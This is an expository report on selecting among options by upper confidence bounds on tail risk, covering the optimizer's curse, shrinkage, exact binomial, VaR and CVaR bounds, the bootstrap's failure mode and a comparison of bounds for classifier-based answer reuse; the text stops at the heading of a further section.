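# Choosing options by upper confidence bounds on their tail risk

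## The choice, the tail risk and why the winner's estimate is too low

Choosing by an upper confidence bound on tail risk is a cautious way to pick one option out of many when test data on each is limited and the main concern is rare, severe losses. The options may be treatment plans, investment policies, engineering designs or machine-learning model configurations. The decision maker compares how risky each option could still be, given the limited data, rather than how risky it looked in the tests. The practice draws on decision analysis and on ranking and selection, a branch of statistics concerned with finding the best of a finite set of options from noisy measurements.

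Choosing by upper confidence bounds on tail risk can avoid picking an option that looks best only because its test results were lucky. It can also rule out every useful option, leaving one that is safe only because it does very little. The result depends on the number of options, the number of tests and the shape of the loss distribution.

### One case and two tasks

Suppose a reservoir operator must choose among K = 20 rules for releasing water (the options). The operator simulates each rule in M = 5 kinds of season (the test conditions), from drought to a wet spring with late snowmelt. One option in one condition is a cell, so there are 100 cells. With 200 simulated runs per cell, the operator has 20,000 runs. Each run yields a utility, the income from power, and a loss, the flood damage downstream. The two need separate measures because a rule that holds the reservoir nearly empty causes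 no floods but sells almost no power. The operator wants high utility subject to a risk limit, the largest tail risk the operator will accept. Regret is how much less utility the chosen option has than the best option that truly satisfies the limit.

The same 100 cells can serve two different tasks. If the operator's licence demands one fixed rule for all seasons, a natural way to judge a rule is by its worst season. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) does this for mean losses, scoring each option by its worst mean over a set of scenarios and defining the best option as the one with the smallest worst mean. For the same problem, Li, Wan and Hong (2025), in *Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection*, prove that a sequential procedure guaranteed to find the best option in the long run has to keep sampling all M conditions of that option but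 only one condition of each of the others. That makes K + M − 1 cells, or 24 of the operator's 100. The other rules need only one cell each because a single sufficiently bad season is enough to rule a release rule out, while clearing a rule requires checking all five seasons. Their theorem assumes normally distributed noise around a mean and does not carry over directly to tails, where even a bad cell may need very many runs to reveal its large losses.

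If the operator may switch rules with the season, the task becomes five separate choices among 20 options each. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) draws this second task as a decision tree in which chance determines the stratum (here, the season) and the decision maker then chooses an option. The post separates the goal of picking the best option within each stratum from that of estimating the value of the whole tree. An analyst can pick options reasonably well and still estimate the tree's value badly.

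### Three numbers for the tail

Tail risk is any number that summarises the worst part of a loss distribution. For example, suppose one rule is run twenty times. Twelve runs cause no damage, and the other eight cause the following losses, in millions of dollars: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 12 and 40. For now, we treat these twenty losses as the complete distribution, not as a sample. The mean loss is $3.25 million.

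The exceedance probability is the probability that the loss is larger than a stated level, $P(L > x)$. The damage exceeded 10 million in two of the twenty runs, so the exceedance probability at that level is 10%. When a loss above the level counts as a failure, the exceedance probability is the failure rate.

Value at risk (VaR) turns the question round. The analyst fixes a small probability β and looks for the smallest level that losses exceed with at most that probability:

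$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta = \min\{x : P(L > x) \le \beta\}.$$

With β = 10% the answer is 4, since two runs in twenty did more damage than 4 and three did more than 3.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction β of outcomes, where β is called the tail fraction. The worst 10% here are the runs at 12 and 40, so CVaR is 26. When β does not correspond to a whole number of runs, CVaR is the average of $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ over all $u$ between 0 and β, which gives the same value in this example. Many authors label CVaR by the complement, 1 − β, and would write "CVaR at 90%" here.

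If the 40 becomes 400, the exceedance probability is still 10% and VaR is still 4, but CVaR rises from 26 to 206. Someone who fears ruin will probably prefer CVaR because it responds to this change. But estimates of CVaR depend on very few observations. With 200 runs and a tail fraction of 5%, only ten runs determine the estimate, and one of them may account for most of it.

### What an upper bound promises

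In practice the operator has a sample, and the sample gives an estimate of the tail risk. An upper confidence bound is a number $U$, which the operator calculates from that sample by a fixed recipe, such that

$$P(U \ge R) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $R$ is the true risk and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The recipes differ between failure rates, VaR and CVaR, and so do the assumptions they need.

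The probability in this definition refers to repeated samples, in which the true risk is fixed and the bound varies. Suppose a release rule has a true failure rate of 2%, and a thousand operators each draw their own 200 runs and compute a bound by the same method with δ = 5%. On average, at least 950 of them will get a bound at or above 2%. The rest will get one below 2% and won't be able to tell from their own data that it is too low. So a bound of 3% does not mean that this rule has a 95% chance of a failure rate under 3%. That claim would need a prior, a distribution over how risky such rules tend to be before anyone has tested this one.

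The numbers β and δ are easy to mix up because people often set both to 5%. The tail fraction β defines which bad outcomes the operator cares about, while δ is the chance that the operator's bound on them is too low.

Plug-in selection treats the estimated risk as the true risk, while conservative selection uses the upper bound instead. If no option's bound is below the risk limit, the operator abstains, either by selecting nothing or by keeping a fixed fallback such as the present rule. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, lists abstention and safe defaults among the actions open to a decision maker and gives abstention its own utility, which may be negative. This is sensible because otherwise a method that always abstains would have a perfect safety record with no apparent drawback.

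The words "upper" and "lower" cause confusion because their meaning depends on what the bound is a bound on.

| Quantity | Acting on the upper bound | Acting on the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, tail risk | pessimistic | optimistic |
| Reward, utility, score | optimistic | pessimistic |

A lower bound on a safety score serves the same purpose as an upper bound on a loss. Simeone, for instance, defines value at risk on utility, as the largest utility that an action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. This is a lower quantile, and if the loss is minus the utility, it is the VaR above with its sign changed. By contrast, the "upper confidence bound" method used in sequential experiments and game-tree search puts the upper bound on reward, so it favours options that might still turn out well. This report uses "optimistic selection" to mean giving uncertain options the benefit of the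 doubt on reward, risk or both. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* would use optimism first and caution second, putting the testing effort into the options that look best and then making a final choice that penalises any remaining uncertainty.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if each option's estimate is right on average, the estimate for whichever option wins is biased. Choosing the option with the best estimate favours options that are good, but also options whose estimation errors make them look better than they are. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

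In the simplest case, three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85. So the winner's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. This shortfall grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty.

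Equal options are the worst case. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values apart, at −Δ, 0 and Δ, and here the numbers in the original paper were wrong. Smith and Winkler's correction of 2007 blames an error in the simulation model and gives a disappointment that falls much more slowly as the options separate:

| Spacing Δ, in standard deviations of the estimates | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected | Probability of picking the best option |
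|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the right option nearly three times in four but still overestimates it by more than half a standard deviation.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a short proof, which works just as well for risks. Write $\hat R_k$ for an unbiased estimate of option $k$'s true risk $R_k$, let $w$ be the option with the lowest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly safest. Then

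$$\hat R_w - R_w \;\le\; \hat R_w - R_b \;\le\; \hat R_b - R_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is the safest option, and the second because $w$ has the lowest estimate. Over repeated samples the right-hand side averages zero, so the other two terms average zero or less. On average, the winner's estimate is therefore too low for its own true risk and does not exceed even the true risk of the safest option.

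In the reservoir example, suppose that all 20 rules have a true failure rate of 2% in a given season. Each rule then fails four times on average in 200 runs. But the lowest count among the 20 rules averages 0.86 failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of about 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate. In three repetitions out of ten, the winning rule has no failures at all. With ten times as much data, 2,000 runs per rule, the lowest estimate averages about 1.4%, which is closer to the true rate but still too low.

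When rules must meet a risk limit, this estimation error can lead to choosing one that exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 1% and each of the twenty rules has a true risk of twice that. A single rule tested alone would appear to meet the limit, with two failures or fewer, about 24% of the time. When all twenty are tested, at least one appears to meet it in 99.5% of repetitions, and plug-in selection approves it.

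The error depends on whether the operator picks a separate rule for each season or one rule for all five. With separate rules, each season's winner has an estimated risk of about 0.4% on average, and averaging over the seasons does not remove the error, because all five estimates tend to be too low. With one rule for all seasons, the operator first takes each rule's worst estimate over the five. Because the estimates are noisy, the worst is usually too high, averaging 3.2% if the true rate is 2% in every season. The lowest of twenty such figures then averages 1.9%, so the two errors nearly cancel, but only by coincidence. If all the risk is in a single season, taking the worst season does not raise the estimate, and the winner's average is again 0.4%.

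The errors also need not be independent. Smith and Winkler point out that options often share an uncertain input, such as the amount of oil in a field that one could develop in several ways, and that positively correlated errors make the disappointment smaller. An error that raises every estimate equally doesn't favor any option, which is a reason for the operator to run all twenty rules on the same simulated storms.

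The size of this effect is harder to establish outside simulations, because nobody observes the true value of the options that lost. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, had unusually good data on 5,610 Californian road projects from 2000 to 2014, including every contractor's bid and the final payment to the winner. The state chose the lowest bidder in 86% of cases. The winning bids summed to $24.88 billion and the projects cost $27.65 billion. The paper's model attributes about 67% of the overrun to selection (95% interval 49% to 82%) and 24% to bids that were too low across the board (0% to 45%). These intervals are wide, and the split relies on the 131 projects that drew a single bid, where selection could play no part. The model also assumes that the spread of the bids approximates the spread of the true costs. On this evidence, choosing the lowest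 bid probably contributed more to the overrun than optimism or strategic underbidding, the conventional explanations for such overruns.

Picking the lowest number may still have been the right decision. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a preprint on randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimate from the regret of picking the wrong winner, defined as the gap in true means between the best treatment and the chosen one. In its simulations, choosing by the uncorrected estimate gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments really differed, even where that estimate exaggerated the winner's value. The preprint and other papers construct confidence intervals for this value that account for having picked the winner. However, the preprint's setting has no risk limit and assumes equal noise in all the treatments. Under those conditions, choosing by upper bounds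 instead makes little difference. For example, if every release rule has 200 runs, the rule with the fewest failures also has the lowest upper bound on its failure rate. The ranking can change only when some options have more data or steadier losses than others.

### Shrinkage, the first alternative to a bound

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian and does not use a confidence bound. The decision maker starts with a prior for the true values, combines it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and chooses by the resulting posterior means. If the true risks of such options are spread normally around a mean μ with standard deviation τ, and an option's estimate $\hat R$ has standard error $s$, then

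$$\text{posterior mean} = \mu + b\,(\hat R - \mu), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

The factor $b$ lies between 0 and 1. It leaves precise estimates nearly unchanged and pulls noisy ones most of the way back to μ, which is why the method is called shrinkage. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö show, without assuming any particular distribution, that if the prior is correct, the expected gap between the chosen option's posterior mean and its true value is zero. Selection adds no bias here because the posterior mean is already conditioned on all the data, including the data that made this option the winner.

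Shrinkage can change the choice as well as the estimate. Suppose release rules fail 2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point between rules. Rule A failed once in 200 runs (0.5%) and rule B failed 20 times in 2,000 (1.0%). Plug-in selection chooses A. The formula, which is only a rough fit for counts this small, gives $b$ = 0.20 for A and 0.72 for B. The posterior means are then about 1.7% for A and 1.3% for B, so choosing by posterior mean selects B.

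The weak point is the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions would come from, and several readers of the LessWrong essay raised the same doubt. One answer is to estimate μ and τ from the spread of the options themselves, a method called empirical Bayes. *SAGE* (2026), a preprint on choosing prompts for language models, does this for a series of improvements that each won a noisy comparison. The noise was larger than the estimated spread of true effects, so the correction was substantial, and the preprint describes its own uncorrected cumulative gain of 29.4% as optimistically biased. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) apply shrinkage to online experiments in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. Both preprints deal with typical effects, but for tail risk the prior would have to describe how often rare disasters happen across options, where data are scarcest and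 the prior matters most.

Shrinkage and an upper bound both make rule A look worse because there is little evidence for it, but they differ on options that look bad or have barely been tested. For a rule with 8 failures in 200 runs, shrinkage lowers the estimated failure rate from 4% to about 2.4%, while a 95% upper bound raises it to about 7%. For a rule with no runs, shrinkage gives the average of 2%, while the only valid upper bound without further assumptions is 100%. Someone who makes many moderate decisions and wants to be right on average has good reason to prefer shrinkage. The argument for the upper bound is based on losses that the decision maker can't average out over many decisions.

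## Bounding the tail risk of one option from a finite sample

To calculate an upper bound on a failure rate, an operator needs only a count of the failures. For VaR, the operator needs the ranking of the losses, and for CVaR, their sizes plus some limit on how large a loss can get. The simplest setting is a single cell, meaning one release rule in one season, with n runs.

Every method here assumes that the runs are independent and come from the distribution that the option will face in use. The runs are not independent if, for example, the operator reuses one simulated storm in all 200, because they then succeed or fail together. A rule that fails in 2% of storms would show no failures 98% of the time, and the operator would calculate a bound as if each run had used a different storm.

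### Failure rates

Suppose a rule failed s times in n runs. For any candidate failure rate p, the operator can work out the probability of seeing s failures or fewer. The higher the candidate rate, the smaller this probability. The upper bound U is the rate at which it has dropped to δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{s}\binom{n}{i}\,U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

This is the exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound, and most statistical software calculates it as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(s + 1, n − s) distribution. With no failures, the sum has only one term and the solution is

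$$U = 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

For δ = 5% this is close to 3/n. So 200 runs without a failure give a bound of 1.5%.

Hoeffding's bound is simpler and looser. It adds a margin to the observed failure rate that depends only on n and δ:

$$U_H=\frac{s}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

It holds for the mean of any loss between 0 and 1, so its margin has to be wide enough for the most variable case, a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Rare failures vary far less than that. With δ = 5%:

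| Failures | Estimate | Exact binomial bound | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| 4 in 200 | 2% | 4.5% | 10.7% |
| 40 in 2,000 | 2% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 400 in 20,000 | 2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

In the preprint *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) apply both bounds to language models that answer a question only when an uncertainty score is low enough. The failure rate is the share of wrong answers among those given, and the number of answers given is random. Their proof fixes this number, so that the number of errors follows a binomial distribution and both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Their stated assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. But the proof uses independence, and exchangeability alone is not enough, since data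 such as the 200 runs of one storm can be exchangeable without being independent.

The exact bound usually holds more often than its stated confidence level, because failures come in whole numbers. If a rule's true failure rate is 2%, the 95% bound from 200 runs is too low only when the sample has no failures, which happens in 1.8% of repetitions rather than the allowed 5%.

The exact bound still requires many runs. With a risk limit of 1%, no rule can qualify on 200 runs, because the bound is 1.5% even with no failures. The operator needs 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. Hoeffding's bound would require 14,979 runs with no failures. A rule with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, completes 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. With 2,000 runs, the exact bound allows up to 12 failures, and this rule passes about 79% of the time.

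Ranking rules A and B by their upper bounds puts B ahead, as shrinkage did, whereas plug-in selection put A ahead. A failed once in 200 runs, which gives an upper bound of 2.35% on its failure rate. B failed 20 times in 2,000 runs, which gives 1.45%. This ranking doesn't require a prior for how risky release rules tend to be.

### Value at risk

VaR is a level of loss, and the operator can bound it by picking one of the observed losses. The simplest choice is the largest. For this to be too low, every run must have fallen below the true VaR. Each run does so with probability at most 1 − β, so the chance that all n do is at most (1 − β)^n. The largest loss is therefore a valid bound once

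$$(1-\beta)^n\le\delta.$$

For the 95% quantile (β = 5%) and δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 runs. The probability that all runs miss a 5% event is 5.1% with 58 runs (0.95^58) and 4.8% with 59. For the 99% quantile the minimum is 299, the same as for showing that a failure rate is below 1%, because both calculations use the probability that n runs all miss a 1% event.

These numbers hold for any loss distribution, including unbounded ones. They depend much more on β than on δ. With both at 5%, bounding the 95% quantile takes 59 runs. Cutting only δ to 0.1% raises the number of runs to 135, while cutting only β to 0.1% raises it to 2,995.

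Nuclear engineers know this calculation as Wilks' formula. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to the field at the beginning of the 1990s. The maximum varies a lot from one sample to the next. In 45% of repetitions, the largest of 59 losses exceeds the 99% quantile, which may be far higher than the 95% quantile the engineer wanted to bound. The paper's remedy is to use the second or third largest loss, which requires 93 or 124 runs, respectively, instead of 59 for the 95% quantile.

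In general, the r-th largest loss is a valid bound if the probability of fewer than r runs at or above the true VaR is at most δ. This is again a binomial calculation. With the operator's 200 runs and β = 5%, the fifth largest loss is a valid bound with 97.4% confidence, while the sixth largest falls short of 95%, at 93.8%. The plug-in estimate would be the eleventh largest. 200 runs are too few for a 95% bound on the 99% quantile, since the largest loss lies below that quantile 13% of the time.

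A valid bound on VaR also doesn't show how bad the outcomes beyond it can be. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) criticizes the 59-run method on these grounds, using a deliberately oversimplified device that has 2,500 equally likely states, each with its own risk value. An analyst who tests 59 random states obtains an interval that covers 95% of the risk distribution with 95% probability. If 25 of the states are dangerous, the analyst misses all of them in about 55% of repetitions, even though the bound on VaR can be correct every time.

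### Conditional value at risk

CVaR does take account of the losses beyond VaR, and for that reason it is harder to bound. The usual starting point is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far a sample can stray from the true distribution at all levels of loss simultaneously. In its one-sided form, with probability at least 1 − δ (for δ up to one half), every level x satisfies

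$$P(L>x)\;\le\;\hat P(L>x)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat P(L>x)$ is the share of the sample above x. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the two-sided form for quantiles and CVaR, which has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

To get from this band to CVaR, recall that CVaR is the average of $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ over all u from 0 to β. The average splits into two pieces:

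- For u above ε, the band implies that the true $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ is at most the sample's VaR at u − ε. The operator can read this off the data.
- For u below ε, the sample gives no information, because there may be a share ε of losses larger than anything observed. All the operator knows is that no loss exceeds its maximum possible value, b.

Adding the pieces gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\,b+\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\Big)\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\beta-\varepsilon}.$$

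If ε is at least β, the bound is b. Thomas and Learned-Miller published this bound as a sum of reweighted order statistics in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (2019). The one-line form comes from *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), and *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives it as a special case of a wider family.

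With n = 1,000, β = 5% and δ = 5%, the worst 5% of the sample is 50 runs and ε is 3.87%, or 38.7 runs. The bound keeps the 11.3 largest losses as observed and replaces the other 38.7 with the maximum possible loss. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same replacement for averages, where a share ε of the sample is set to the worst possible value.

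A cruder bound adds a fixed margin to the estimated CVaR. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) proves that if two distribution functions on the same range differ by at most ε, their CVaRs differ by at most the range times ε/β. For losses in [0, 1] the margin is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which comes to 0.77 for 1,000 runs and 0.24 for 10,000, again with β and δ at 5%. A margin of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 is close to useless. To bring it down to 0.1, the operator would need about 60,000 runs for one cell.

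Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, had earlier found an upper bound with a better dependence on the tail fraction. For losses between a and b it is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta+(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\beta n}}.$$

As the tail fraction β shrinks, the margin grows with 1/√β rather than 1/β, although the constants inside the root are larger. At δ = 5%, it is smaller than the simple margin when β is below about 7%. Brown's proof requires a continuous loss, so it does not cover many practical cases, such as a loss that is exactly zero in most runs. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) later proved concentration results for any bounded variable.

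To see what the refinements are worth, take a sample in which all of the worst 5% of losses equal 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated CVaR is then 0.2, and the upper bounds at δ = 5% are:

| Runs | Runs in the worst 5% | Simple margin | Brown | Thomas and Learned-Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
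| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is never worse than the simple margin. Whether it is better than Brown's depends on the data. In examples like this one, where all losses in the tail are equal, it is lower than Brown's only when those losses exceed about 0.17. Thomas and Learned-Miller reported that their upper bound was significantly tighter in most but not all of their experiments. Unlike Brown's, their bound doesn't require the loss to be continuous or its minimum to be known.

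The bound requires a known maximum loss, b. The 2019 paper stated the opposite, and Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, corrects it. A large maximum can make the bound much looser, even if losses rarely come near it. With 1,000 runs, the bound is at least 77% of b, even if every observed loss was zero. If the operator's engineers revise the worst conceivable flood from 100 million dollars to 400 million, that minimum rises from about 77 million to 310 million with no new runs.

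A different mistake comes from confusing losses with rewards. When higher values are better, the relevant tail is the lower one, and Brown's two inequalities swap roles. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) identifies this mistake in a published algorithm by Tamkin and colleagues, which applied the inequality for losses to rewards. Its margin therefore grew with 1/√β instead of 1/β, and the resulting performance guarantee contradicted a proven lower bound on regret.

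### Why tails are expensive, and how much of the cost is avoidable

Few runs fall in the tail, and their number varies. With 200 runs, between 5 and 16 lie beyond the true 95% quantile in about 95% of repetitions. So a number of runs that seems large enough to estimate a mean provides only a small sample of the tail.

Part of the looseness, however, comes from the DKW band, which has the same width everywhere even though a sample determines the far ends of a distribution much more precisely than the middle. With 1,000 runs, the band allows an error of 3.9 percentage points at the 95% quantile, while a margin designed for that one point would be about 1.1. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore considers a second band, based on the Berk–Jones statistic. For a continuous loss, the probability that a new loss falls below the i-th smallest of n observed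 losses exactly follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, and a band built from these distributions is narrower near the ends. According to the paper, both bands still hold much more often than the stated 1 − δ, because they cover every quantile at once rather than just the one risk measure.

The exact binomial bound offers another way round the problem. Fix a level t before looking at the data, and let $p_t$ be the probability of a loss above it. In the worst fraction β of outcomes, losses above t make up a share of at most $p_t/\beta$ and cost at most b each, while the rest cost at most t. So, as long as $p_t$ is no larger than β,

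$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\;\le\;t+(b-t)\,\frac{p_t}{\beta},$$

and the operator can put the Clopper–Pearson bound in place of $p_t$. Suppose the operator fixed t = 0.25 and none of 1,000 runs exceeded it, as in the example with tail losses of 0.2. The bound on $p_t$ is 0.30% and the bound on CVaR is 0.29, compared with more than 0.8 in the table. With 200 runs it is 0.47, where the other methods gave 1. If ten of the 1,000 runs had exceeded the level, the bound would be 0.50. An operator with no idea where to set t can try several levels, but then has to divide δ among them.

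This calculation also shows that, even when no run exceeds t, any method must allow for unseen losses above t with a probability of about 3/n. Such losses could make up a share 3/(nβ) of the tail, which is three divided by the number of tail observations. This share is 6% with 50 tail observations and 30% with ten.

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound for losses in [0, 1] whose margin is smaller when the CVaR is low, because the CVaR replaces the full range of losses under the square root. The unknown CVaR then appears on both sides of the inequality, so the paper rearranges the inequality to leave only the estimated CVaR in the bound.

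### The bootstrap

Many analysts would use the bootstrap instead. They draw 200 runs with replacement from the 200 observed, calculate the new sample's CVaR, repeat this a few thousand times and take the 95th percentile as the upper bound. This method doesn't require specifying a maximum loss and usually gives a much lower bound than the methods above.

The bootstrap bound can be too low because resampling can't produce a loss larger than the largest one observed. Suppose a rule has a loss of 0.1 in ordinary runs and a disastrous loss of 1 in one run out of 200. Disasters then make up a tenth of the worst 5%, and the true CVaR is 0.19. But 37% of samples of 200 runs contain no disaster, so every resample gives a CVaR of 0.1, and the bootstrap bound is also 0.1. The bound therefore fails at least 37% of the time when the intended failure probability is 5%. With 400 runs, it still fails at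 least 13% of the time. For the same disaster-free sample of 200 runs, the binomial method with t fixed at 0.1 would give 0.37, which is nearly twice the true CVaR but is a valid upper bound.

The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the population in the respects that matter for the estimate. This is often reasonable with several hundred observations in the tail and no single loss that dominates the average. With only ten tail observations the assumption is risky, and choosing the rule with the lowest bound adds to the risk. If twenty rules all had this loss distribution, at least one of their samples would almost certainly contain no disaster, and that rule's bootstrap bound would be among the lowest.

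### Losses without a maximum

Sometimes nobody can name a credible upper limit b on the loss. Bounds on failure rates and VaR don't need one, but without b or some other assumption, no finite upper bound on CVaR can hold for all loss distributions with the promised probability. This is because an event so rare that 99% of samples miss it can be added to any distribution. The loss from that event can be arbitrarily large, so it can push the true CVaR above any number the operator would have calculated from those samples.

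The extra assumption has to limit how much the unseen part of the tail can contribute. One option is a bounded moment. If losses are never negative and the mean of the squared loss is at most B, then the worst share ε of outcomes contributes at most √(Bε) to the average, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This quantity replaces εb in the derivation above:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{B\varepsilon}}{\beta}+\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\Big)\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\beta-\varepsilon}.$$

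Suppose the operator assumes a root-mean-square loss of at most 10 million dollars, so that B = 100 in millions squared. At β = 5%, this assumption alone limits CVaR to 44.7 million. The unseen part still accounts for 39 million after 1,000 runs and 22 million after 10,000, so testing improves on the assumption only slowly.

The contribution of the unseen part shrinks faster under a stronger assumption on the tail. If losses are sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, meaning that their tails fall off at least as quickly as those of a normal or an exponential distribution, it shrinks almost in proportion to ε rather than √ε. Flood damage may well have a heavier tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) studies the sample estimate of CVaR under these assumptions, but it only limits how far the estimate can lie above the true CVaR. An upper bound on the true CVaR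 requires a limit on how far the estimate can lie below it, which the paper leaves to future work. All such assumptions concern the part of the distribution that the sample doesn't reach, so the operator has to defend them on physical or economic grounds. A generous cap on losses, such as the value of everything on the flood plain, may be easier to defend than a bound on a moment.

### A comparison on real classifiers

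*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026), a preprint, examines how much the choice of bound matters in practice by comparing nine families of bounds. In its application, a small classifier assigns a user's request to an intent such as "check calendar". If the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, the system reuses a stored answer. Otherwise, it pays for a call to a large language model. The risk is the share of all requests that receive a wrong stored answer, and the benefit is the share answered from storage. The options are the 100 possible thresholds, and Basu picks the lowest one that a bound certifies.

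Two of the four datasets, MASSIVE and NyayaBench v2, have real classifier outputs. Basu simulated the confidence scores for the other two, CLINC-150 and Banking77. To calculate the bounds, Basu used 549 of the 1,102 requests in MASSIVE, which has 8 intents, and 134 of the 280 requests in NyayaBench v2, which has 20. The table gives the percentage of held-out requests answered from storage at δ = 10%, with "none" where no threshold passed.

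| Bound | MASSIVE, limit 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | NyayaBench, limit 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | none | none | 51.5 | 94.0 | 3.4 | 26.0 |
| Empirical Bernstein | none | 6.0 | 67.3 | 94.0 | 3.4 | 23.3 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 48.5 | 59.1 | 83.9 | 100.0 | 18.5 | 32.9 |
| Betting | 6.0 | 62.7 | 83.9 | 96.0 | 18.5 | 41.1 |
| CVaR, β = 20% | none | none | none | none | none | none |

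The first four rows use the same correction for testing 100 thresholds. The empirical Bernstein bound resembles Hoeffding's but uses the sample variance. The betting bound, due to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, works like a gamble against each candidate value m of the risk. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(X − m) for each observed loss X, choosing the stake λ from earlier observations only. If m is the true risk, the game is fair and the wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The upper bound is the largest m for which the wealth has not reached 1/δ.

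On MASSIVE, Clopper–Pearson gives tighter bounds than betting at limits of 1% and 10%, and the gap at 1% is very large. This contradicts Basu's abstract, which says betting gives the tightest bounds on all four datasets, apart from a variant that borrows data from another domain. Betting probably does worse here because Basu caps the stake at one half, which roughly doubles the bound when there are no errors. At the 1% limit, Clopper–Pearson allows two errors in 549 requests, while betting with the cap allows none. Clopper–Pearson, which dates from 1934, remains hard to improve on for binary losses, but betting also handles losses of varying size.

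The choice of bound also affects Basu's advice on sample size. The preprint uses Hoeffding's margin to recommend about 120 verified examples before relying on stored answers at a 10% limit. With the exact bound, 22 examples without an error would be enough. Basu also sought a separate guarantee for each of the eight intents in MASSIVE, but obtained one only for the largest, which had 167 examples. The others had between 32 and 78, so a looser bound than necessary may partly explain why they received no guarantee.

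The results in the CVaR row reflect Basu's choice of margin as well as the tail risk itself. On the two real datasets, the CVaR bound certified no threshold at any limit up to 20%. On the simulated ones, it certified 19.1% of requests for CLINC-150 at the 10% limit and none for Banking77. Basu used the simple margin, with a more conservative correction for the 100 thresholds. On MASSIVE this margin is 0.40, twice the highest limit tested, so no threshold could have passed even with no observed losses. Without any correction the margin would be 0.23, which is still above the highest limit.

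The same data allowed a better bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate. When a loss is either 0 or 1 and the error rate is below β, CVaR is the error rate divided by β, so limiting CVaR to 10% at β = 20% is the same as limiting the error rate to 2%. On MASSIVE, Clopper–Pearson certified a threshold at that limit, and the system could answer 59% of requests from storage.

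## Keeping the bounds valid across many options and test conditions

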